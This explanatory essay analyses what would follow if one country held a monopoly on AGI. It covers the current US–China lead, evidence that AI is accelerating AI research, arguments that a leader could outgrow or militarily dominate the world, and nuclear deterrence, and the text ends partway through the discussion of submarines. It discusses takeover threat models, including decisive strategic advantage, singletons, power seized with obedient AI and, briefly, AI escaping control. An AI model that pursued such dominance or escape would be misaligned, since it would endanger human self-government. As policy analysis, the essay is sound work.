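# If One Country Held a Monopoly on AGI: What Would Happen to the Rest of the World

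## What is an AGI monopoly, and how close is any country to one?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work at least as well as people can. A country would have a monopoly on AGI if every such system fell under its jurisdiction, whether companies or the government ran them. As of December 2026, no country has one. Researchers and officials take the possibility seriously because a handful of firms in two countries make the most capable models, and because AI has begun to speed up the research that produces better AI.

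A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Training one takes a great deal of compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them. Training produces weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, and weights can be copied like any other file. Some developers publish their weights, which makes their models "open-weight". Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the models, which are then called "closed" or "proprietary".

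Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The usual explanation of how it might soon follow AGI is an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over the work of improving AI and each improved version does that work faster. Much of the disagreement about AGI monopolies stems from different views on whether this will happen, and how fast. A three-month lead may matter a great deal if progress accelerates in this way, but little if progress is steady.

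A monopoly could take several forms. One company might have the only AGI. Several companies in the same country might have it, competing for customers but answering to the same courts, export rules and security services. Or the state might run the project itself. The form matters to buyers abroad because rival companies can undercut each other, at least until their government steps in, whereas access to a state project is a matter of foreign policy from the start.

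A private company and a government project also differ in how much power an AGI monopoly could give them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, rates a private company as the least likely to end up ruling the world. The company's own government starts with far more hard power, can watch what the company does, and can seize control once the stakes are clear. A government project has no stronger domestic authority above it, so only other countries could check it.

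That argument assumes that the government knows what its companies are building. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that it does. The US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, and the leading labs understand the technology better than their regulators. The Pentagon also designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, even as American forces were using the company's model Claude in operations in Iran. Segal thinks there is little question that in China, by contrast, the Communist Party is in command.

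### From a monopoly to world domination

A country has a monopoly on AGI if it is the only one with AGI, regardless of how much it could do with it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. Forethought imagines a project that could automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm every other military without bloodshed, and stop rival projects by sabotage, persuasion or force. Forethought calls this list speculative, and it depends on a large intelligence explosion. A state that reached AGI a few months before a nuclear-armed rival would have a monopoly for those months, but not obviously anything close to a decisive strategic advantage. It might instead have what the research organisation RAND calls a decisive economic advantage,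 which is a self-reinforcing economic lead.

An AGI monopoly could lead to what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton, a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. The concept is broader than world government. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise leaves people alone. It could also contain a great variety of people and groups pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does.

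On Bostrom's account, a decisive lead in AI is a short step from a monopoly, because the agency that holds it could stop anyone else from catching up, above all in the technologies its security depends on. But it would have to choose to do so, and Forethought points out that the winning project could instead give power back, for instance by publishing its models or handing the weights to political leaders. As a partial precedent, the United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not use the bomb to take over the world, although its stockpile was so small for much of that time that it is debatable whether it could have. Even if the leading country did not use its advantage, other countries' independence would depend on its restraint, and a later government could abandon that restraint.

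### Three losses, and who faces them

People often put the worry about an AGI monopoly by saying that everyone else would become a spectator. That runs together three different losses.

Other countries could lose income, a say in decisions, and security. If the leading state's AI does the work that people elsewhere now sell, their wages and their countries' export earnings could fall while the profits go to the leading state. Segal notes that AI firms could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxation or content moderation. Those states would keep their parliaments and elections, but their legislators would have to consider how a foreign supplier might react before passing a tax. Security here means the ability to defend one's territory and deter an attack.

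Income, security and political voice can change independently, and a policy that protects one may do nothing for the others. For example, Forethought recommends that countries outside the first AGI project receive major benefits and credible reassurances that nobody will violate their sovereignty, which would cover income and security. But votes would go to a coalition of democracies, with weights fixed in advance. Someone in a country outside the coalition might be safe and richer than today, yet have no voice in how the project used its AGI. A country could also keep its army and its place in international negotiations while getting steadily poorer relative to the leader.

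How exposed a country is depends on what it has that the leader wants or fears. The non-leading states fall roughly into four groups.

- The second-ranked power, at present China, has its own advanced AI companies, chip industry and nuclear weapons. It is the state most likely to end a monopoly by catching up, and probably the one that would see a monopoly most directly as a military threat.
- Suppliers of essential equipment hold something the leader cannot quickly replace. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Forethought counts a threat to withhold semiconductor manufacturing components among the ways other countries could obtain the leader's model weights.
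- Other middle powers, such as India, Germany and the UK, have markets, talent, energy or money, but no single choke point. Segal reports that middle powers hope to gain an edge in some layer of the technology, and that spreading AI through their economies will count for as much as inventing it.
- Poor countries with little leverage have few chips and no market the leader would miss. Segal is unsure whether control over one's own AI is more than a pipe dream even for the middle powers, and he rates the chances of developing economies lower still.

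The groups overlap. Japan is a middle power that also makes chip equipment, and a poor country with an important mineral is better placed than one without.

### The American lead in December 2026

The strongest publicly available models are American. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind. The most recent measurement, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), scores models on a composite index of benchmarks and finds the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, which an earlier Claude had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

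Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of roughly four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. One natural explanation is that some open-weight developers tune their models to the public tests, in which case the private figure is more accurate.

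All of these compare open models with closed ones, which is only a proxy for comparing China with the United States. Ergo, for example, is open but American. Chinese companies may have closed models better than Kimi, and the American labs certainly have internal models better than the ones they sell. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that anyone looking only at public models could miss the recent acceleration entirely ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, the loop behind an intelligence explosion). Outsiders therefore don't know the real gap between the best American and the best Chinese lab, and the three-month estimate could be too high or too low.

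The gap in compute is much larger than the gap in scores. According to Segal, as of May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15%. Those figures are a year and a half old, but a five-to-one lead could shrink considerably and still be large. Chinese developers stay within months of the frontier on a fraction of the hardware, which suggests that ideas spread quickly or that efficiency can make up for many missing chips. We can't tell from this whether either would still hold if the leader's own AI were producing the ideas.

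### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 looking at internal data from Anthropic and interviewing about 15 of its employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when one includes other labs' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

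A doubling may sound modest. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why it would take a far larger change in the work itself. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The argument goes in steps:

1. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, better algorithms have to account for the whole speed-up, so they must be improving *more* than twice as fast. Cotra's figure is 2.5 to 3 times, which is what one gets if algorithms normally supply between half and two-thirds of progress. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra continues with 2 to 3.
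2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Suppose the two matter equally, so that progress varies with the square root of each. Then labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so merely holding the new pace takes ever more labour. That brings the present figure to perhaps 10 times.

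Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and the square in the second step depends on a deliberately simple model. If the gains compound, Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

A less dramatic explanation is possible. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI's models had their own doubling of pace in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025. Perhaps each company has had one doubling from the same technique, and Anthropic had it later. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's doubling, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

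There is a similar dispute over OpenAI's data on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the prediction error of the company's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The LessWrong user gw, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), thinks the obvious explanation is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then got the gains from two years of ordinary human research all at once.

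Outsiders cannot settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's researchers saw that evidence and favored AI assistance as the explanation, which deserves some weight. The acceleration at Anthropic therefore looks fairly well supported, but the claim that it will keep compounding is still a forecast.

Whether faster progress leads to a monopoly depends more on its cause than on its size. Rivals can copy a training technique, and if nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic caught up with OpenAI that way. But if the speed comes from having the best AI researcher in-house, the leading lab benefits most and need not share that researcher. The gap in capability would then grow even if the lag in days stayed constant, because at twice the old pace, 93 days cover as much progress as 186 days used to. So far, the public record doesn't clearly show the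 gap widening. The open-weight flagships that Raschka lists were two to six months behind at release, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had the shortest lag, at 64 days.

### What a monopoly would still require

No one has built AGI yet. Today's models do a growing share of AI research but don't yet lead it. In one extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, quoted by Mowshowitz, the writer Benjamin Todd projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. Automating AI research would still fall short of automating essentially all cognitive work, but it might be the quickest way to get there.

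If an American company built AGI first and Chinese laboratories were still a few months behind, the United States would have a monopoly for those months. Several American companies might well share that monopoly under one government, since the leading American developers have similar capabilities. A short monopoly is therefore much easier to imagine than a lasting one. How much a short one matters depends on how fast an intelligence explosion is. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if the explosion were rapid, because months might separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. If progress were slower, the second country would build AGI before the first had gained much from its lead.

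To keep its monopoly, the leading country would have to keep improving its AI faster than rivals could catch up, or stop them from catching up by denying them chips or using force. It would also have to keep its methods and weights secret. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought American labs were so poorly protected that China could steal what it needed, and that a stolen automated researcher would let China start its own intelligence explosion. A thief would need only one copy of the weights and enough compute to run it at scale.

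## Could one country's economy outgrow the rest of the world?

A head start of a few months would matter far more if the leading country could use it to outgrow everyone else. It could keep growing faster than other countries until it produced nearly everything, without attacking anyone or breaking an international rule. Tom Davidson makes this case in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a self-described speculative essay that leaves military responses aside.

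The argument is about shares of world output. Other countries might keep getting richer in absolute terms and still end up with a combined share of less than 1%.

### Why the largest economy might pull away

Economies now grow roughly exponentially, meaning by about the same percentage each year. If two countries grow at the same rate, their relative sizes don't change. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and it still would be after a century of equal percentage growth.

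AGI might change this by changing where labour comes from. Today a country can turn its output into more factories, but it can't turn it into more workers. If AI and robots could do all the work, it could. More output would pay for more chips and robots, which would do more work and produce more output. The growth rate would then rise as the economy got bigger. Davidson calls this superexponential growth and illustrates it with a hyperbolic formula:

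Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time, and k sets how strongly size feeds back into growth. The formula implies that the growth rate at any moment is k times the current size of the economy, so an economy twice as big grows twice as fast. Suppose k is 0.01 and two economies start at sizes 2 and 1:

| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
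| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

In the formula, the larger economy's output becomes infinite at t = 50. Real growth would run into physical limits first, and the formula is only meant to describe the period before growth reaches those limits.

The smaller economy in this example follows the same path as the larger one, 50 periods later. The lag stays constant, but the difference in size keeps growing. In the notes to the LessWrong edition of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson gives a more realistic version. A country whose economy is 50% larger than another's is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3%. If both follow the same accelerating path, the larger economy stays 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, so the larger economy is 128 times the size of the smaller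 one.

The argument depends on very fast growth. Output has historically doubled about every 30 years, and it would have to double every couple of years for one country to dwarf the rest in this way. Davidson thinks doubling times of weeks may be possible at the limits of technology, but acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

### The leader needs more than half of world output

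The formula treats each country as isolated from the others. Countries that trade extensively behave more like one large economy, so we should expect the largest trading bloc to grow fastest, even if the largest country is outside it. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while other countries kept trading with each other, the rest of the world's economy would start out three times as large as the US economy. With k at 0.01 again and starting sizes of 3 and 1, it would be 21 times as large by t = 30.

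Davidson concludes that the leader needs to start with more than half of world output. Such a country could outgrow the others without trading with them, so it could threaten to refuse trade unless the terms preserved its lead. A country with a quarter of world output couldn't make that threat, because without a deal its share would shrink towards zero.

In considering whether one country could produce more than half of world output, Davidson uses the Industrial Revolution as a precedent. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. The United States now produces one unit of output for every three produced elsewhere. If AGI multiplied US output by eight relative to everyone else's, that ratio would become 8 to 3, giving the United States nearly 73% of the total. By the same calculation, China's share would rise from about 20% to two-thirds.

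Britain's rise is weak evidence because it is a single, ambiguous precedent. It took four centuries and never brought Britain anywhere near half of world output, and other countries then industrialised and caught up. A bloc wouldn't need to increase its share so much, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. But they would have to act together, and some members might worry that a majority of the bloc would later join together to outgrow them too.

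The leader would also struggle to grow alone because no country can make everything it needs. Chip production in particular is split among several countries, and a leader that cut itself off would have to reinvent ASML's lithography techniques before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson replies that the break would hurt everyone. If output fell to a third on both sides, a leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half. The leader could also decouple gradually, so that its growth only slowed for a while. In an economy that doubles every year, or eventually every week, a short period of slower growth might seem worth accepting in exchange for permanent dominance.

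That reply depends on how evenly the damage is spread. Suppose the leader starts with 60% of world output. If its output falls to a third of its former level because it lacks some essential machine, while everyone else's falls only to two-thirds, the leader's share drops to about 43% and the rest of the world has the larger economy. The countries that make essential equipment therefore matter a good deal, at least until the leader learns to do without them.

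### Could other countries copy fast enough?

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is technological diffusion, the spread of techniques and products from the leader to others through trade, copying, hiring or theft. Followers can imitate the leader's technologies, which is usually easier than discovering new ones. This is partly why Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long stretches of the twentieth century.

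AI has spread in the same way so far. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying American training techniques and improving on them. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published a graph showing how performance rose with the amount of compute used to answer. Davidson thinks the graph alone made it easier for others to build similar systems. Customers who buy access to a model can also train their own models on its output. And it seems unrealistic to stop a rival from getting a single chip or robot and taking it apart.

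A determined government could block some of these channels, but its own companies would have strong reasons to keep them open. AGI would give the leading country a huge supply of cognitive labour. To get the most out of it, companies would need factories, raw materials and manual workers, and most of those are abroad. In Davidson's example, American AI systems tell workers in Germany how to build new kinds of robots with the machines already in German factories. If only one American company had such AI, it could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains. If several competed, the German factory owners might keep most of them. Either way, the robots would be in Germany, where the government could tax them and where they would build the next generation.

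Each such sale would benefit the American seller and the German buyer. It would also teach other German companies something about how to make the technology, and nobody would pay the United States for that. A government that wanted the largest possible share of future world output would have to forbid these sales or charge for the knowledge they spread. Either policy would make the country poorer in the short run and risk losing the business to Chinese companies. Davidson also thinks that excluding friendly democracies for the sake of dominance would offend many Americans.

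Davidson therefore concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. Davidson can imagine two ways this might happen. A small group that had seized power with the help of obedient AI might want dominance for its own sake. More likely, the United States and its allies might extend their existing export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A Chinese-led bloc could do the same against its rivals.

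Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, thinks this overstates how much effort it would take. He argues on LessWrong that engineers who take apart a foreign product work at human speed. If the leading country's AI were making progress at 100 times the normal pace, the product would be obsolete by the time they understood it. Spying would also get harder, because fewer and fewer humans would know anything worth stealing.

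Davidson replies that goods and techniques would also spread faster in an economy growing 100 times as fast, and that copying should speed up at least as much as inventing if both sides have superintelligent AI. Kokotajlo points out that for some months only one side would have it, and Davidson largely accepts this. Davidson estimates that in a rapid intelligence explosion, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers who are also much smarter and think four times as fast. If German companies had only the second-best AI, they might well be too slow to keep up.

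Whether they could use the best AI instead depends on whether the leading country has competing labs or a single project. Rival American labs would compete to sell it to them, but a single American project that had also invented the new products would have good reason to stop German customers from using its AI to copy those products.

The outcome depends just as much on whether followers get comparable AI before the leader has rebuilt its physical economy around robots. Davidson expects AI software to improve very quickly during the intelligence explosion and then level off, after which followers would soon have AI nearly as good as the leader's. If the rebuilding then took many years, followers would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects the software improvement and the rebuilding to overlap, so the leader would already have most of the world's useful factories and machines by the time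 followers had comparable AI.

Davidson calculates how fast physical capital would have to grow for a single company to outgrow the rest of the world, which would be harder for a company than for a country. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. If a company somehow acquired $1 trillion of it and had nine months before rivals matched its AI, its capital would need to double every month. Davidson would bet against growth that fast immediately after AGI and expects a doubling time of about a year, although according to a later note in the essay, faster growth is more plausible once a software intelligence explosion has run its course.

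A country would start from a much better position. If it had a quarter of the world's capital and doubled it every year while everyone else's stood still, it would overtake the rest in about 19 months. To do so in six months, it would have to double its capital every four months or slightly faster. The three- or four-month lag between the best American models and the best open-weight ones would give it even less time. On these numbers, a short lead isn't enough unless robots can build robots much faster than Davidson expects or the lead grows.

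A lead might instead shrink. In a 2019 post, Kokotajlo argued that a company could keep a lead of a few months to three years through a period of fast progress and end up able to take over the world. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (Kokotajlo, 2021) retracts a central step of that argument, which confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time ("DSA" is decisive strategic advantage). In Kokotajlo's toy model, each project makes progress in proportion to the number of ideas it can use. If every project keeps its discoveries secret, the leader gets further ahead in ideas but stays the same number of months ahead, like the first of two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, its rivals get those ideas too, and its lead in months shrinks dramatically.

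Davidson's growth formula assumes the first case, in which the lag stays constant. That may be roughly right if the leader's own AI makes most of the discoveries and the leader keeps them secret, which is the situation a fast intelligence explosion would create. It is wrong if progress still comes mainly from work published and products traded worldwide. The growth argument is therefore strongest if such an explosion happens, and without one, diffusion looks like a serious obstacle.

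### Claiming resources in space

Even a huge economic lead might not last. Davidson expects growth to stop once a country has every possible technology and has used up the available resources. Countries behind it would keep growing until they reached the same limits, closing the gap.

Resources in space could make the gap permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could collect the rest might increase its output up to a billionfold, if it had enough raw materials. If the leader has 90% of world output when this becomes feasible, and every country claims a part of the solar system in proportion to its economy, the leader would own 90% of the resources for good. Other countries could then no longer catch up by learning what the leader knows.

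In that example the leader is already dominant, and space only locks in its dominance. It is less clear that a country with 60% of world output could take more than 60% of the solar system. Other countries would see this coming and have strong reason to resist, unless the leader could convince them that it would respect their sovereignty. But the first country to arrive might be able to claim nearly everything, and Davidson leaves the question open. The whole argument is far from testable, and it assumes that nobody later takes the resources back by force.

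### RAND's model of a decisive economic advantage

Davidson's argument has only one variable, the size of the economy. Sytsma (2026), in the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, splits the lead into several parts and asks when they reinforce each other. In this sense, a leader has a decisive economic advantage when feedback in the economy keeps widening its initial lead until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter. Large outside shocks could still end the advantage. Having it doesn't imply that the leader could coerce anyone, or would want to.

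The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them:

- The technology gap is the difference in how good their AI and other production methods are.
- The deployment gap is the difference in how widely they use AI across the economy.
- The hardware gap is the difference in the chips, data centres and energy available to run it.
- In some runs there is also a gap in ordinary capital, such as factories, which adjusts slowly.

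Together these determine the income gap. In the model, which covers 20 years, the leader gets a head start of 3 to 24 months, which then fades.

When there is enough hardware, two equations decide the outcome. Leaving out the fading head start, they are:

change in technology gap = λₓ × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λ_z × deployment gap

λₓ and λ_z describe what each gap would do if left alone. A negative value means that it shrinks, for example because the follower copies the leader. β is the strength of learning by doing, since using AI widely generates data that improve it. ρ is how far better AI leads to wider use.

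Each gap can shrink when left alone and still grow in combination with the other. With both λs negative, the lead grows without limit if

βρ > λₓλ_z

Suppose both λs are −0.2, so that each gap would halve in about three and a half years on its own. The product of the λs is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.25, their product is 0.0625, which is larger, so the lead keeps growing. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel.

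A chip shortage limits how far the leader can deploy its AI, but it may not protect the follower, because the leader is richer and can spend more on chips. In the model, higher income pays for more hardware, which allows more deployment, which improves the technology and raises income again. If this loop is strong enough, the shortage keeps the follower from catching up because it can't afford enough chips.

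Finally, λₓ can be positive, meaning a lead in technology widens even without deployment. Sytsma labels every such run an intelligence explosion, a much broader use of the term than usual. Even at the highest value of λₓ in the model, the technology gap would take over a year to double on its own.

### What happened in the simulations

Nobody knows the true values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma's model drew them at random from wide ranges 4,000 times. Depending on the length of the head start and how fast capital adjusted, 20% to 24% of runs converged, meaning the lead eventually disappeared, and 39% to 62% reached a 100-fold income gap within 20 years. For two blocs that start level, a gap that large requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. The remaining runs also diverged, but the leader's income in them was on average only about 30% higher after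 20 years.

Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% included an intelligence explosion in Sytsma's sense. Another 80 runs reached it by reinvesting in hardware, and only two by the development flywheel alone, because deployment usually ran into a hardware shortage first. In a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median time to the gap of about 10 years with an explosion and 14.5 years without one.

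These percentages reflect the ranges Sytsma chose and are not probabilities. The most important range is the one for λₓ, which runs from −0.30 to 0.50 with every value equally likely. Because λ_z is always negative, any positive λₓ meets the condition for instability. Five-eighths of the λₓ range is positive, so the choice of range alone guaranteed that at least five-eighths of the runs would diverge. Someone who thought a self-reinforcing technology lead was unlikely would choose a different range and get far fewer 100-fold gaps.

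The upper end of the range also assumes some diffusion. Sytsma starts from the rate at which AI software now improves, assumes that automating AI research would make this four times as fast, and counts half of the improvement as relevant to the wider economy. Sytsma then assumes that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lasting gap after rivals have copied what they can. Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about this last fraction, and Sytsma chose its value for simplicity. The model can show what follows from a given rate of copying, but it is not evidence of what that rate would be.

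Sytsma also tested policies a follower could use in runs where the leader's income would otherwise reach 100 times the follower's. The policies begin when the leader's income reaches five times the follower's. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supply chains it needs to build more capacity. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, procurement rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table shows the share of runs in which each policy prevented the 100-fold gap within 20 years.

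| Policy | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works well against a leader that depends on reinvestment, because it interrupts the cycle of reinvestment at several points. It does little against an intelligence explosion, where the technology gap itself causes further widening, and typically delays the outcome by only about a year. Acting earlier helps. In the intelligence explosion runs, strong denial that began early prevented the 100-fold gap about a quarter of the time.

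The encouraging figure of 92.8% describes only about 80 runs, and the model leaves out how the follower would carry out the policy. Denial just changes some parameters, at no cost to the follower and with no retaliation. In reality, a bloc with a fifth of the leader's income could hardly keep chips from the leader unless it controlled something the leader needed to make them.

Sytsma lists many other simplifications in the model. The blocs don't trade goods or services with each other, although trade is central to Davidson's argument and might either spread technology or discourage followers from building their own. There are no third countries or alliances, and AI never malfunctions, escapes control or gets misused. Followers also catch up at the same rate however far behind they are. If they caught up faster when further behind, which seems plausible because they would have more to copy,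 some of the runaway leads would level off at a very large gap.

The main lesson I take from the model is that a lead in AI can compound without an intelligence explosion, even if followers copy the technology fairly freely. Sytsma compares this with DeepSeek, which nearly matched American models but did nothing to match American data centres. America's roughly five-to-one lead in compute is one of the gaps that would matter in such a case.

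### If organisations set the pace

Both Davidson and Sytsma assume that better AI leads fairly directly to more output. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) instead expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than the technology will, though they regard advanced AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years because of regulations and safety risks. An earlier essay by two of the three, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), compares AI to electricity and the internet, which it counts as normal technologies even though they changed a great deal.

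If this is right, the leader's economy can't grow fast enough for the gap to widen explosively, because its own hospitals, courts and companies would also adapt slowly. In the earlier RAND model from *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), economies in which AI agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce grow at least 25 percentage points faster by 2045 than economies that use AI only as a tool. Partial adoption brings much smaller gains.

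Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to stay widely available, which would give followers something close to the leader's AI. They doubt that AI is close to automating research as a whole, and see a "growing chasm" between how well it does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This test covered only today's agents, and they plan to repeat it as models improve.

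AGI could, by definition, do the work of organisations that are slow to change. New companies could start with AI doing every job, and a government that wanted to dominate could remove regulations, but not everywhere at once. Some delays also come from the physical world or from what voters will accept. I think such bottlenecks could plausibly slow the early years of an AGI economy considerably, but it is much less clear that they would last for decades in a country determined to remove them.

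Even if organisations are slow to change, some countries could still pull ahead of others. If every country had similar AI, the one that reorganised fastest would gain the most, and that might not be the country that built AGI first. Sytsma thinks China's record of building infrastructure and deploying technology on a large scale could give it an advantage that doesn't depend on having the best models. Export controls that kept China a few months behind the frontier would not remove that advantage.

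## Could the leader dominate by force, and could rivals prevent it?

Outgrowing the rest of the world would take years, but a leading state that turned its AI into weapons might dominate sooner. The best-known argument that it could is Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 forecast about systems that nobody has built yet.

The argument starts from the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, which was well dug in and had about as many troops, tanks and guns as the American-led coalition. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the difference to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, mainly in guided munitions, sensors and early stealth aircraft.

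Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Each year of lead would then be worth at least ten years of ordinary progress, so a lead of two or three years would match the technological gap between the US-led coalition and Iraq in the Gulf War. Automated factories could also produce huge numbers of drones and interceptors. He thinks the advantage would be decisive even against a nuclear power, because better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its launchers.

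If anyone is going to have that much power, Aschenbrenner wants it to be an alliance of democracies. A dictator with a robot army and police force would no longer have to fear a coup or an uprising, so the regime might never end. A two-year lead would also let the democracies pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that they could control their systems, but they would probably rush if they were only two months ahead.

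Aschenbrenner argues that the lead would also make a non-proliferation deal possible. Once China saw that it had lost the race, it would accept limits on dangerous AI, and the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI. He doubts that a treaty between equals would hold, because a few months of secret work could give one side a decisive lead. By contrast, the nuclear reductions of the 1980s left each side with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating.

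METR's finding that AI research has sped up fits Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI around 2027, but the two-year lead has not appeared. At the rate he uses to convert a lead in AI into a lead in military technology, the American lead of three or four months in public models would be worth about three years, far less than the coalition had over Iraq. Washington and Beijing have begun to talk about AI, though neither has won the race.

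Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, which limits what the Gulf War can tell us about a contest with China or Russia.

### What the leader would have to defeat

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker's cities. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), says that this capability turned conflicts between major powers from wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, into auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weak state that cares more about the outcome can therefore outbid a strong one. North Korea's economy is tiny beside South Korea's or America's, yet neither country can safely invade it.

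To attack a nuclear-armed rival without facing retaliation, the leader would have to destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once (strategists call this a "splendid first strike"), prevent the order to retaliate, or shoot down whatever the rival launched. Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025), in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, examine all three and expect deterrence to survive, though they say a sudden jump in AI capabilities could change that.

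### Submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest target. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar, so searchers must rely mostly on low-frequency sound. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Winter-Levy notes that nuclear submarines are quiet enough to collide with each other. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed a single boat could lose most of its large cities.

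AI could help find submarines by combining weak signals from sonar, the small magnetic disturbance of a steel hull, and the faint wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes large constellations of radar satellites to look for wakes and laser satellites to look for hulls at depths of up to about 200 metres. But radar picks up wakes only in certain conditions, and the lasers need clear skies. Pimpale thinks continuous tracking would take fleets of underwater drones, which currently struggle to operate on their own.

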